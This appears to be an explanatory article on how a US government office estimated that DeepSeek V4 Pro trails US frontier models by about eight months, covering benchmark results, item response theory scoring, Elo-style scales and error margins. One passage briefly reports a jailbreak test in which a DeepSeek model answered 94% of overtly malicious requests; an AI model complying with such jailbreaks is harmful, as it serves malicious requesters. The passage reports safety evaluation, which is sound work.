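# How CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind US frontier models

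## What did CAISI report, and which tests lie behind it?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. On 1 May 2026, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models that US developers had released to the public.

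The office dates from June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China (PRC, the label CAISI uses for Chinese models), as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* described in September 2025. The office has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* of October 2026. A month later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*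 (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 as a preview, and CAISI's eight-month estimate applies to that version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 49 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. CAISI could therefore test it on its own machines, whereas it had to use online services to reach models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that an official version, V4-Pro-0813, followed in August, and Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* that its weights had also become available for download.

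### The headline result

CAISI based its estimate on benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare AI models. CAISI used a statistical method from exam research to combine results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. The scores resemble chess Elo ratings, and CAISI set the scale so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

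The distance between two models can be expressed as a score gap or a time lag. A score gap is the difference in points between their capability scores at one date. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a gap of 460 points. A time lag is how many months after US models a Chinese model reaches the same score. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

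V4 Pro was the most capable PRC model CAISI had evaluated up to then. DeepSeek's own test results would put it closer to the frontier than CAISI's estimate does. CAISI read those results as placing V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that the model trails the frontier by three to six months.

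CAISI also compared prices. It looked for a US model that did not perform much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one). Only GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, qualified, which is why it appears alongside two flagship models in the results table. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

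CAISI released its page on 1 May and updated it on 2 May without noting what had changed. One early copy of the results survives in a Hacker News thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, where a commenter called ollin pasted the table. Every figure in the copy matches CAISI's current page, but two footnote marks are missing, one for an unusual scoring method and the other for an estimated result. Such marks are easily lost when someone copies a table by hand, and ollin may have copied it after the update, so what CAISI changed remains unknown.

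### Nine benchmarks in the table, sixteen in the chart

CAISI's results table covers nine benchmarks in five domains. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, where the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
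| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

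V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by very uneven margins. The gap is 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but at most seven points on the other six benchmarks, including a tie on PUMaC 2024. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, yet its capability score is 199 points lower.

The three benchmarks with the wide gaps test quite different skills. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. In PortBench, a model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI built the first two benchmarks and keeps PortBench private. For ARC-AGI-2, it used the "semi-private" set, whose tasks only a few outside parties may have seen.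 CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as held-out and uncontaminated, so a developer should not have been able to train on them, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders cannot easily rerun tests that are kept secret. Of the nine benchmarks, only GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified also appear in the main comparison tables of *DeepSeek-V4*.

Some entries in the table need care. V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate. CAISI had results for only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the score on the full set, so the figure adds no evidence beyond the challenges V4 Pro attempted. CAISI did not publish how many challenges that was or explain why the rest were missing. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber benchmark in the table, and it shows the widest gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The ARC-AGI-2 cell for GPT-5.4 mini is empty because of technical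 problems with the run. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 by averaging over tasks, which differs from the official method, so its figures are not directly comparable with the public rankings.

Small differences in the table may mean nothing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, reprinted V4 Pro's results and added margins of error. V4 Pro's PortBench score is 43.8 ± 5.4, and that margin is too wide to support its three-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini. The margins are about 1.2 or 1.3 points for the mathematics scores, and the report gives none for the cyber estimate.

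CAISI took the eight-month estimate from a chart based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Seven of those benchmarks are not in its table. CAISI did not list the seven in May, but its July report suggests what six of them were. The July chart combined nine current benchmarks with six "historical" ones: Cybench and CVE-Bench in cyber, Breakpoint in software engineering, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in science and general knowledge. These add up to 15, the number CAISI gave for that chart. If the May chart used the same six, one of its 16 benchmarks is still unidentified.

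The chart covers models from well before 2026, and some of the information about them comes from the older benchmarks. The published table isn't enough to reproduce the capability scores, let alone the lag, because it gives scores for only four of the 35 models. Those scores are percentages for whole benchmarks, while CAISI's calculation uses results on individual tasks.

### How CAISI made the results comparable

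Two evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model if they use different settings, especially for how much the model reasons before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 72.9% with reasoning off and 90.1% at maximum effort.

CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum effort and followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the other settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the length limits and the two values that control randomness in the output. This gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, and it can change scores substantially. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that its developer had supplied.

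CAISI chose to run the model on cloud servers with H200 and B200 chips. In the July report, CAISI explained that it downloads the weights of DeepSeek models from the sharing site Hugging Face rather than querying DeepSeek's online service, and warned that tests through such a service could give different results. Running the weights itself let CAISI know exactly which model it was testing, but for the closed US models it had to rely on what the companies served.

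For the July report, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. GPT-5.5's scores on the eight benchmarks that the May and July tables share are identical once rounded, so CAISI very probably used the same version in May. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring capability, particularly on hacking tasks, which a safeguard might block. But it means that part of the comparison is with a version of the model that ordinary users could not get.

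Some benchmarks require a model to act over many steps, such as reading files, running a command, looking at the output and trying again. The model does this through an agent program, often called a scaffold, that carries out its commands and returns the results. CAISI ran every model with the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute. It also gave every model the same token budget per task, which was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, where the model has to fix real faults in open-source software.

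Weighted tokens exist because an agent reads far more than it writes. At each step the model typically receives the whole history of the task again, so a plain count would consist mostly of rereading. CAISI's formula is

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is what the model writes, including its reasoning. Unique input counts each piece of incoming text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new material, and rereading brings its total input to 10 million. Its weighted use is 100,000 tokens for output, 46,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input. The sum is 346,000, which still fits the SWE-Bench Verified budget. Commercial providers similarly charge most for output and least for input the system has already stored. For GPT-5.4 mini, CAISI listed $4.50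 per million output tokens, $0.75 for fresh input and $0.075 for stored input.

A common token budget prevents a model from winning by using more tokens, but it may still suit some models better than others. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified in its own framework, with a command-line tool, a file editor, up to 500 steps and a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of 512,000 tokens. It reported 80.6%, and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and names the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget as likely reasons. DeepSeek listed Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, and CAISI measured 79%. V4 Pro therefore scored nearly seven points lower under CAISI's conditions, but Opus 4.6 only about two. The published numbers don't show whether V4 Pro depends more on a familiar set-up or DeepSeek's set-up inflated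 its score.

To check for errors in its installation, CAISI tried to reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, on GPQA-Diamond. It got 90%, against DeepSeek's 90.1%. That is good evidence that the weights were intact and the basic settings correct. It is weaker evidence about the agent tests, including PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro did badly, because answering a multiple-choice question involves no scaffold or long chain of commands.

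The last safeguard concerns the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looks nearly level with US models on the tests DeepSeek selected and well behind on several that CAISI selected, so a reader might suspect both parties of choosing tests that suited them. CAISI said it had committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not pick benchmarks based on results. If so, it did not drop tests because V4 Pro did well on them, but the suite still may not be a balanced sample of what AI models are for. Ollin wrote on Hacker News that a less charitable reader could say US models do best on tests only the US government can run. That is too strong for the cyber test, because in July CAISI described CTF-Archive as public, but it fits PortBench.

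### The September 2025 evaluation

An earlier CAISI evaluation, dated 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI measured capability as the share of tasks each model solved. The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber.

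Much of that evaluation covered cost and security. CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", but NIST's announcement doesn't give the lag in months.

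CAISI still worked this way in December 2025, when it published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi to be worse at agentic cyber and software tasks than US models as old as GPT-5 and Opus 4. That is close to a comparison in time, but CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

The December table also repeats the GPT-5 scores from the earlier evaluation, which fit poorly with the claim that V4 Pro performs like GPT-5. V4 Pro scored higher on all four benchmarks that appear in both the December and May tables: 74% against GPT-5's 63.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 86.9% on GPQA, 97% against 91.9% on OTIS-AIME-2025, and 96% against 91.8% on SMT 2025. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, which could explain some of the difference, especially on SWE-Bench Verified. If the older scores stand and the two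 models perform alike overall, GPT-5 must have done better on other benchmarks, but readers can't check this in CAISI's May table because it has no column for GPT-5.

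## How does item response theory turn task results into one score?

Suppose one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. The percentages alone don't show who is stronger. But if enough other students have answered questions from both exams, an examiner can work out how hard each question is and compare the two students fairly. Item response theory (IRT), the statistical method that exam researchers developed for this, estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

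CAISI treated each of 35 AI models as a student and each task in 16 benchmarks as an exam question. It then turned each model's estimated ability into a capability score.

### Ability minus difficulty

CAISI used the simplest form of IRT, the 1PL model, citing its simplicity and its strong predictive performance. The name stands for "one-parameter logistic", because each task has a single parameter, its difficulty. The formula is

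p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given AI model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. Evaluators can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they infer both from the models' successes and failures. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

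A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%. At two units higher it is 88%, and at three it is 95%. The curve of success rate against ability flattens at both ends, so an extra unit of ability raises a model's success rate a lot on a task it solves about half the time, and very little on one it nearly always solves.

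Under the 1PL model, the odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e raised to the difference between their abilities. This ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks, so CAISI can describe the distance between two models with a single number.

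The cancellation works only if success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. That is a strong assumption, and other forms of IRT drop it by giving each task its own slope. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used such a form to analyse safety benchmarks.

### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

The input is a large table with a row for each AI model and a column for each task. Each cell is 1 if the model succeeded, 0 if it failed, and empty if it never attempted the task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix.

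The table contains no abilities or difficulties. The usual way to find them is to look for the values that make the observed results as probable as possible. For any proposed set of abilities and difficulties, the 1PL formula gives the probability of each result in the table. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood:

L = product over all results of p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success contributes p to the product, and a failure contributes 1 − p. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted a likelihood of this kind, with a slope for each task, to results from several AI benchmarks. CAISI wrote only that it had obtained the "best fits" for each model's ability, which suggests something similar.

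A computer program can start with rough guesses for each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then adjust them to fit the results. If the current values predict that a model should solve 60 of 100 tasks and it solved 70, the program raises that model's ability. If they predict that 25 models should solve a certain task and only 20 did, the program raises that task's difficulty. Each change affects the other predictions, so the program repeats the process until the values settle. In the basic version of the method, the predicted number of successes then equals the actual number for every model and every task.

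If a model solves two of three tasks with known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, its best-fitting ability is about 0.80, because at that value its chances of success are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to two. The estimate would be the same whichever two tasks it solved, although failing the easiest and solving the hardest would be a more surprising result. Among models that attempted the same tasks, the 1PL model therefore ranks them by the number solved, and it also estimates how far apart their abilities are.

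If every model solves a task, the likelihood keeps increasing as the task's estimated difficulty falls, so the estimate tends towards minus infinity. If every model fails the task, the estimate tends towards plus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such tasks and added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Liu and colleagues left out tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench that none of their models had solved. CAISI hasn't explained how it dealt with tasks that every model solved or every model failed.

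Another worry is that CAISI had only 35 models as test-takers, while an exam board may have thousands of students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from human test data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers some reassurance, with task difficulties estimated from only 12 models. When the researchers left out one model at a time and refitted the rest, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark they checked. But that result concerns difficulties within one benchmark at a time, and CAISI's fit also has to place 16 benchmarks on a common scale.

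### Why the scale needs an anchor

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every predicted chance of success the same. The results therefore can't determine where zero lies, and the evaluator has to choose a zero point.

Liu and colleagues centred abilities and difficulties at zero. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the averages of its task parameters to zero. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes a comparable index of AI capabilities, sets the average benchmark difficulty to zero during the fit, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

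Epoch AI fixes the scores of those two models, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. CAISI gave margins for all four models in its table, so none of them can be a fixed point, and it did not publish what its anchor is. Only differences between scores from the same fit are therefore meaningful, such as the 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. V4 Pro's score of 800 has no meaning by itself and is not 80% of some maximum.

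### What happens when results are missing

Not every model takes every test, because evaluators add new benchmarks as the old ones become too easy and rarely run old models on all the new ones. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full because older models took earlier, smaller versions. Such gaps aren't random, since newer models also tend to be more capable.

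Simple averages can mislead when models have results on different benchmarks, as CAISI's May table shows. V4 Pro matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks they share, going by the rounded figures, but its average is lower, at 72.1% compared with 72.8%. This is because V4 Pro's average includes a ninth benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where it got 46% and GPT-5.4 mini has no score. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) shows the same problem on a larger scale in simulations, where simple averages can fail substantially when many results are missing and tasks differ in difficulty.

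IRT can leave missing task results out of the likelihood. Skipping the hard tasks doesn't raise a model's score, because the fit compares its successes on the remaining tasks with what their difficulty predicts. In CAISI's fit, V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scores 749.

The method does need some models to be tested on both old and new benchmarks. If one group of models had been tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, no calculation could put their scores on the same scale. Liu and colleagues found that they could fit their statistical model stably with 51% of the possible results, but CAISI has not published what share it had.

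IRT can also be used to estimate a missing benchmark score, as CAISI did for V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. An analyst can estimate each challenge's difficulty from other models' results, and V4 Pro's ability from its existing results. The IRT formula then gives V4 Pro's chance of solving each challenge it didn't attempt, and averaging over the full set gives the estimated score. CAISI did not describe its steps in detail. If it took V4 Pro's ability from the fit across all benchmarks, the cyber estimate partly reflects the model's performance in mathematics and science.

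### Equal weight for each domain

In an ordinary fit, every task counts the same, so large benchmarks dominate the score. CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified has 489 tasks, and OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30. MMLU-Pro, one of the older tests behind the July chart and probably the May one, has more than 12,000 questions by Stanford AIMS Lab's count. Without some correction, a capability score could mostly measure how well a model answers multiple-choice questions.

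CAISI corrected for this by giving equal weight to each of its five domains, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. It published no formula. A natural reconstruction takes the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum, and multiplies each result by a weight w:

ln L = sum over all results of w × [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

w = 1 / (number of domains × benchmarks in the domain × tasks in the benchmark)

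For the nine benchmarks in the May table, this method gives each OTIS-AIME-2025 problem a weight of 1/450, because there are five domains, three mathematics benchmarks and 30 problems in this one. Each CTF-Archive-Diamond challenge gets 1/1,425 and each SWE-Bench Verified task gets 1/4,890. One OTIS-AIME problem therefore counts as much as about three CTF challenges or eleven SWE-Bench tasks.

The weights also help explain why V4 Pro scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 despite beating it on all three mathematics tests. Mathematics counts as one domain regardless of how many tests it contains, and V4 Pro leads there by an average of less than three percentage points. It trails by 14 percentage points in cyber, 17 in abstract reasoning and about 10 in software engineering. With equal weight for each domain, the averages are 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4 Pro, the same order as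 their capability scores.

The actual fit used 16 benchmarks, which changes the shares. If the older cyber tests Cybench and CVE-Bench were among them, CTF-Archive-Diamond made up only a third of the cyber domain's weight, or one fifteenth of the total. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, would make up a fifth of the total, or a tenth if the one unidentified benchmark belongs to the same domain.

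Under the reconstructed formula, a domain counts for less in a model's score if the model attempted only part of a benchmark in that domain. Missing results would therefore give cyber less than its intended share of V4 Pro's score. CAISI could have rescaled the weights to prevent this, but it's unclear from its description whether it did.

### From logits to Elo-style points

Logits are awkward to read, so CAISI converted them to a scale like the one chess players use. On the chess scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. In its July report, CAISI gave the same rule for AI models: 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10. For two models A and B,

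odds of A / odds of B = 10^((score of A − score of B) / 400)

A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, which CAISI rounded to 3 in May. One logit multiplies the odds by e, so it equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Converting logits to points changes only the units and the position of zero, which the anchor sets.

A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. If the model had a 50% chance of success, its odds would rise from 1 to 10 and its chance to 91%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a news report on a later CAISI chart, described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. That can't be right in general, because a 50% probability can't increase tenfold.

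### What the published scores mean

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14, which is a 93% chance. (Taking CAISI's rounded threefold rule literally gives 12.5 times the odds, and still 93%.)

Opus 4.6 scores 999, which is 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 3.1 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have a 76% chance. GPT-5.5 scores 261 points above Opus 4.6, which raises the odds by another factor of about 4.5. Adding points multiplies the odds, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 3.1 × 4.5, or 14, times V4 Pro's.

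The effect of a score gap on success rates depends on how often the weaker model solves the task. The table gives each model's expected success rate on tasks that V4 Pro solves 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Score | Odds relative to V4 Pro | V4 Pro at 10% | V4 Pro at 50% | V4 Pro at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 14.1 | 61% | 93% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 3.1 | 26% | 76% | 97% |
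| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 0.75 | 8% | 43% | 87% |

A 460-point lead raises the success rate by 51 percentage points on the hard tasks in this table but by only nine on the easy ones. Someone who uses a model mainly for work that V4 Pro already does reliably might barely notice the gap.

As in chess, the gap between two models' scores can be read as a head-to-head record, counting only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. The chance that A solves a task and B fails it is p(A) × (1 − p(B)), and the chance of the reverse is p(B) × (1 − p(A)). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of A's odds of success to B's, which under the 1PL model doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. If the 1PL model is right and successes are otherwise independent, GPT-5.5 should win about 14 of every 15 such tasks against V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6 should win about three of every four. CAISI could check these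 predictions by counting, but outsiders would need the results for individual tasks.

### Why percentages hide large gaps

Converting benchmark percentages directly into points, without the fitting, usually understates the gap because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty.

If half the tasks in a benchmark have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2, a model with ability 0 solves 88% of the easy half and 12% of the hard half, so it scores 50%. A model 460 points stronger has an ability of about 2.65. It solves 99% of the easy half and 66% of the hard half, so it scores 82%. Estimating the gap from the two totals alone means comparing odds of 4.7 with odds of 1, which gives about 268 points, more than 40% below the real gap. The estimate is too low because the weaker model already solves most of the easy tasks, which leaves the stronger one little room to do better on them.

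Converting the published results for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro directly in the same way gives gaps of about 280 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, about 260 each on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and between 50 and 75 on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. The two models tie on the mathematics test PUMaC 2024, so the gap there is zero. None of these gaps is close to 460, and the weighted averages of 83% and 63% convert to a gap of only about 180.

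The mismatch doesn't show that CAISI made a mistake, because averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty shrinks the apparent gap, and averaging over whole domains shrinks it further. But the example above uses a simple, made-up spread of difficulties, and only the task-level results could show whether the real spread is wide enough to account for the whole difference between 180 and 460 points.

The effect is strongest near the top of a test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports on a safety benchmark where 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06 on that study's own scale. IRT can separate such models because it accounts for which tasks are hard, or which are more informative in versions that give each task a slope, but the separation depends on very few failures. On OTIS-AIME-2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4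 Pro 97%, a difference of about one problem in 30. A direct conversion fails for GPT-5.5's score because 100% has infinite odds.

### How precise are the scores?

CAISI gave each score a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true value 95% of the time if the statistical model is right. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, or 772 to 828, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, or 703 to 795. The two ranges overlap from 772 to 795.

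Two scores can differ reliably even when their ranges overlap, so it is better to look at the difference between them. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points. V4 Pro's lead is then 51 ± 54 points, a range that just includes zero. V4 Pro is probably the stronger model, but these results don't clearly establish it. The errors may not be quite independent, because both scores rely on the same estimated task difficulties, and CAISI did not publish the information needed to correct for that.

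There is no such doubt about the larger gaps. By the same calculation, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 199 ± 39 points and GPT-5.5 by 460 ± 40 points. The second gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 11 to 18 times V4 Pro's.

The width of an interval depends on how many tasks a model attempted and how informative they were. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the standard formula for the information in one task. In the 1PL case it reduces to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This is largest when p is 50%, and a task that the model solves 96% of the time provides less than a sixth as much information. For a plain, unweighted fit with known difficulties, a margin of ±28 points would require about 590 tasks at the ideal difficulty, and more if many were too easy or too hard. CAISI's three mathematics tests have 143 problems between them, which provide little information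 about models that solve nearly all of them.

GPT-5.4 mini's wider interval is probably related to its missing ARC-AGI-2 results, though CAISI gave no reason for it. CAISI did explain a wider interval in July, when it and the British AI Security Institute jointly assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They wrote that Kimi K3's score had a larger interval than the others because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

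An interval can also measure different kinds of uncertainty. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* summarised a publication on evaluation statistics that CAISI had helped to write. The publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider universe is larger, because another set of questions might have suited the model better or worse. The publication recommends that evaluators disclose their assumptions. CAISI did not specify which kind of uncertainty its capability scores include, or how it calculated the intervals. The calculation matters because a weighted likelihood, which CAISI used, doesn't automatically yield correct intervals.

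In its July table, CAISI listed GPT-5.5's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond as 70.5 ± 2.7. If the benchmark's 285 challenges are treated as a sample from a larger pool, the textbook formula for a standard error, √(0.705 × 0.295 / 285), also gives 2.7 percentage points. The benchmark margins in that table therefore appear to be standard errors, and 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. The margins beside the capability scores measure something different.

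### The unexplained case of PortBench

The 1PL model, as CAISI described it, takes answers that are either correct or incorrect. But on PortBench, the program-rewriting test, CAISI records the percentage of hidden test cases that a rewritten program passes, according to the July report, so a program can score 30% or 85%. CAISI left PortBench out of the cost comparison because of this "continuous scoring".

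CAISI has not explained how it included these fractions in the fit, but there are several ways to do so. An evaluator can set a threshold, as Liu and colleagues did when they counted a repeatedly attempted task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts. An evaluator can also use the fraction directly as the value of y in the log-likelihood given earlier. A third option is a distribution made for fractions, such as the beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) combines with a one-parameter model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* fits fractional and right-or-wrong results together, and CAISI had both kinds.

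These choices can lead to different scores. One model might rewrite every program well enough to pass 44% of its test cases, while another might rewrite 44% of the programs perfectly and fail completely on the rest. Both would get 44% on PortBench, as V4 Pro did. If the fit uses the fractions directly, the two models get the same score. If a program must pass at least half its test cases to count as solved, the first model has solved nothing. CAISI hasn't published results for individual PortBench programs, so outsiders can't tell which of the two V4 Pro resembles more.

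SWE-Bench Verified may raise the same issue, because CAISI's July description also refers to the percentage of test cases passed. However, the May cost comparison singled out only PortBench for its continuous scoring. In May, CAISI said it planned to release a more detailed account of its method soon. The July appendix repeats the 1PL formula but does not cover weights, the anchor or partial credit. For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI referred readers to "prior published reports".

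## How does a capability score become a number of months?

A gap of 460 points means little to anyone who doesn't work with the scale, and Epoch AI's index has the same drawback. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch AI doesn't tie its scores to any outside quantity, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. The evaluation group METR made the opposite trade-off by expressing a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. CAISI used a broad index, then converted the gap into months by working out how long ago US models were at V4 Pro's level.

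There are two ways to convert a capability score into a number of months, and CAISI's report shows signs of both. The first is to find a US model with a score similar to V4 Pro's and count the months between their releases. The second is to compare trend lines, which are straight lines fitted to the scores of each country's leading models over time. Although the two methods measure different things, both give about eight months in this case.

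### Matching V4 Pro to GPT-5

The lag is the time between V4 Pro's release and the release of the US model closest to it in capability. V4 Pro has a capability score of 800. According to CAISI, the closest US model is GPT-5, which isn't in the results table but appears at about 800 on the chart. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released the V4 Pro preview 260 days later, on 24 April 2026, which makes the lag 8.5 months.

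CAISI wrote that GPT-5 had come out "about 8 months ago". By 1 May, the day of the report, it had been out for 8.8 months, which would normally round to nine. CAISI also described Opus 4.6, released in February, as about two months old, when it was between two and three months old. These figures are too approximate for a difference of half a month to be meaningful.

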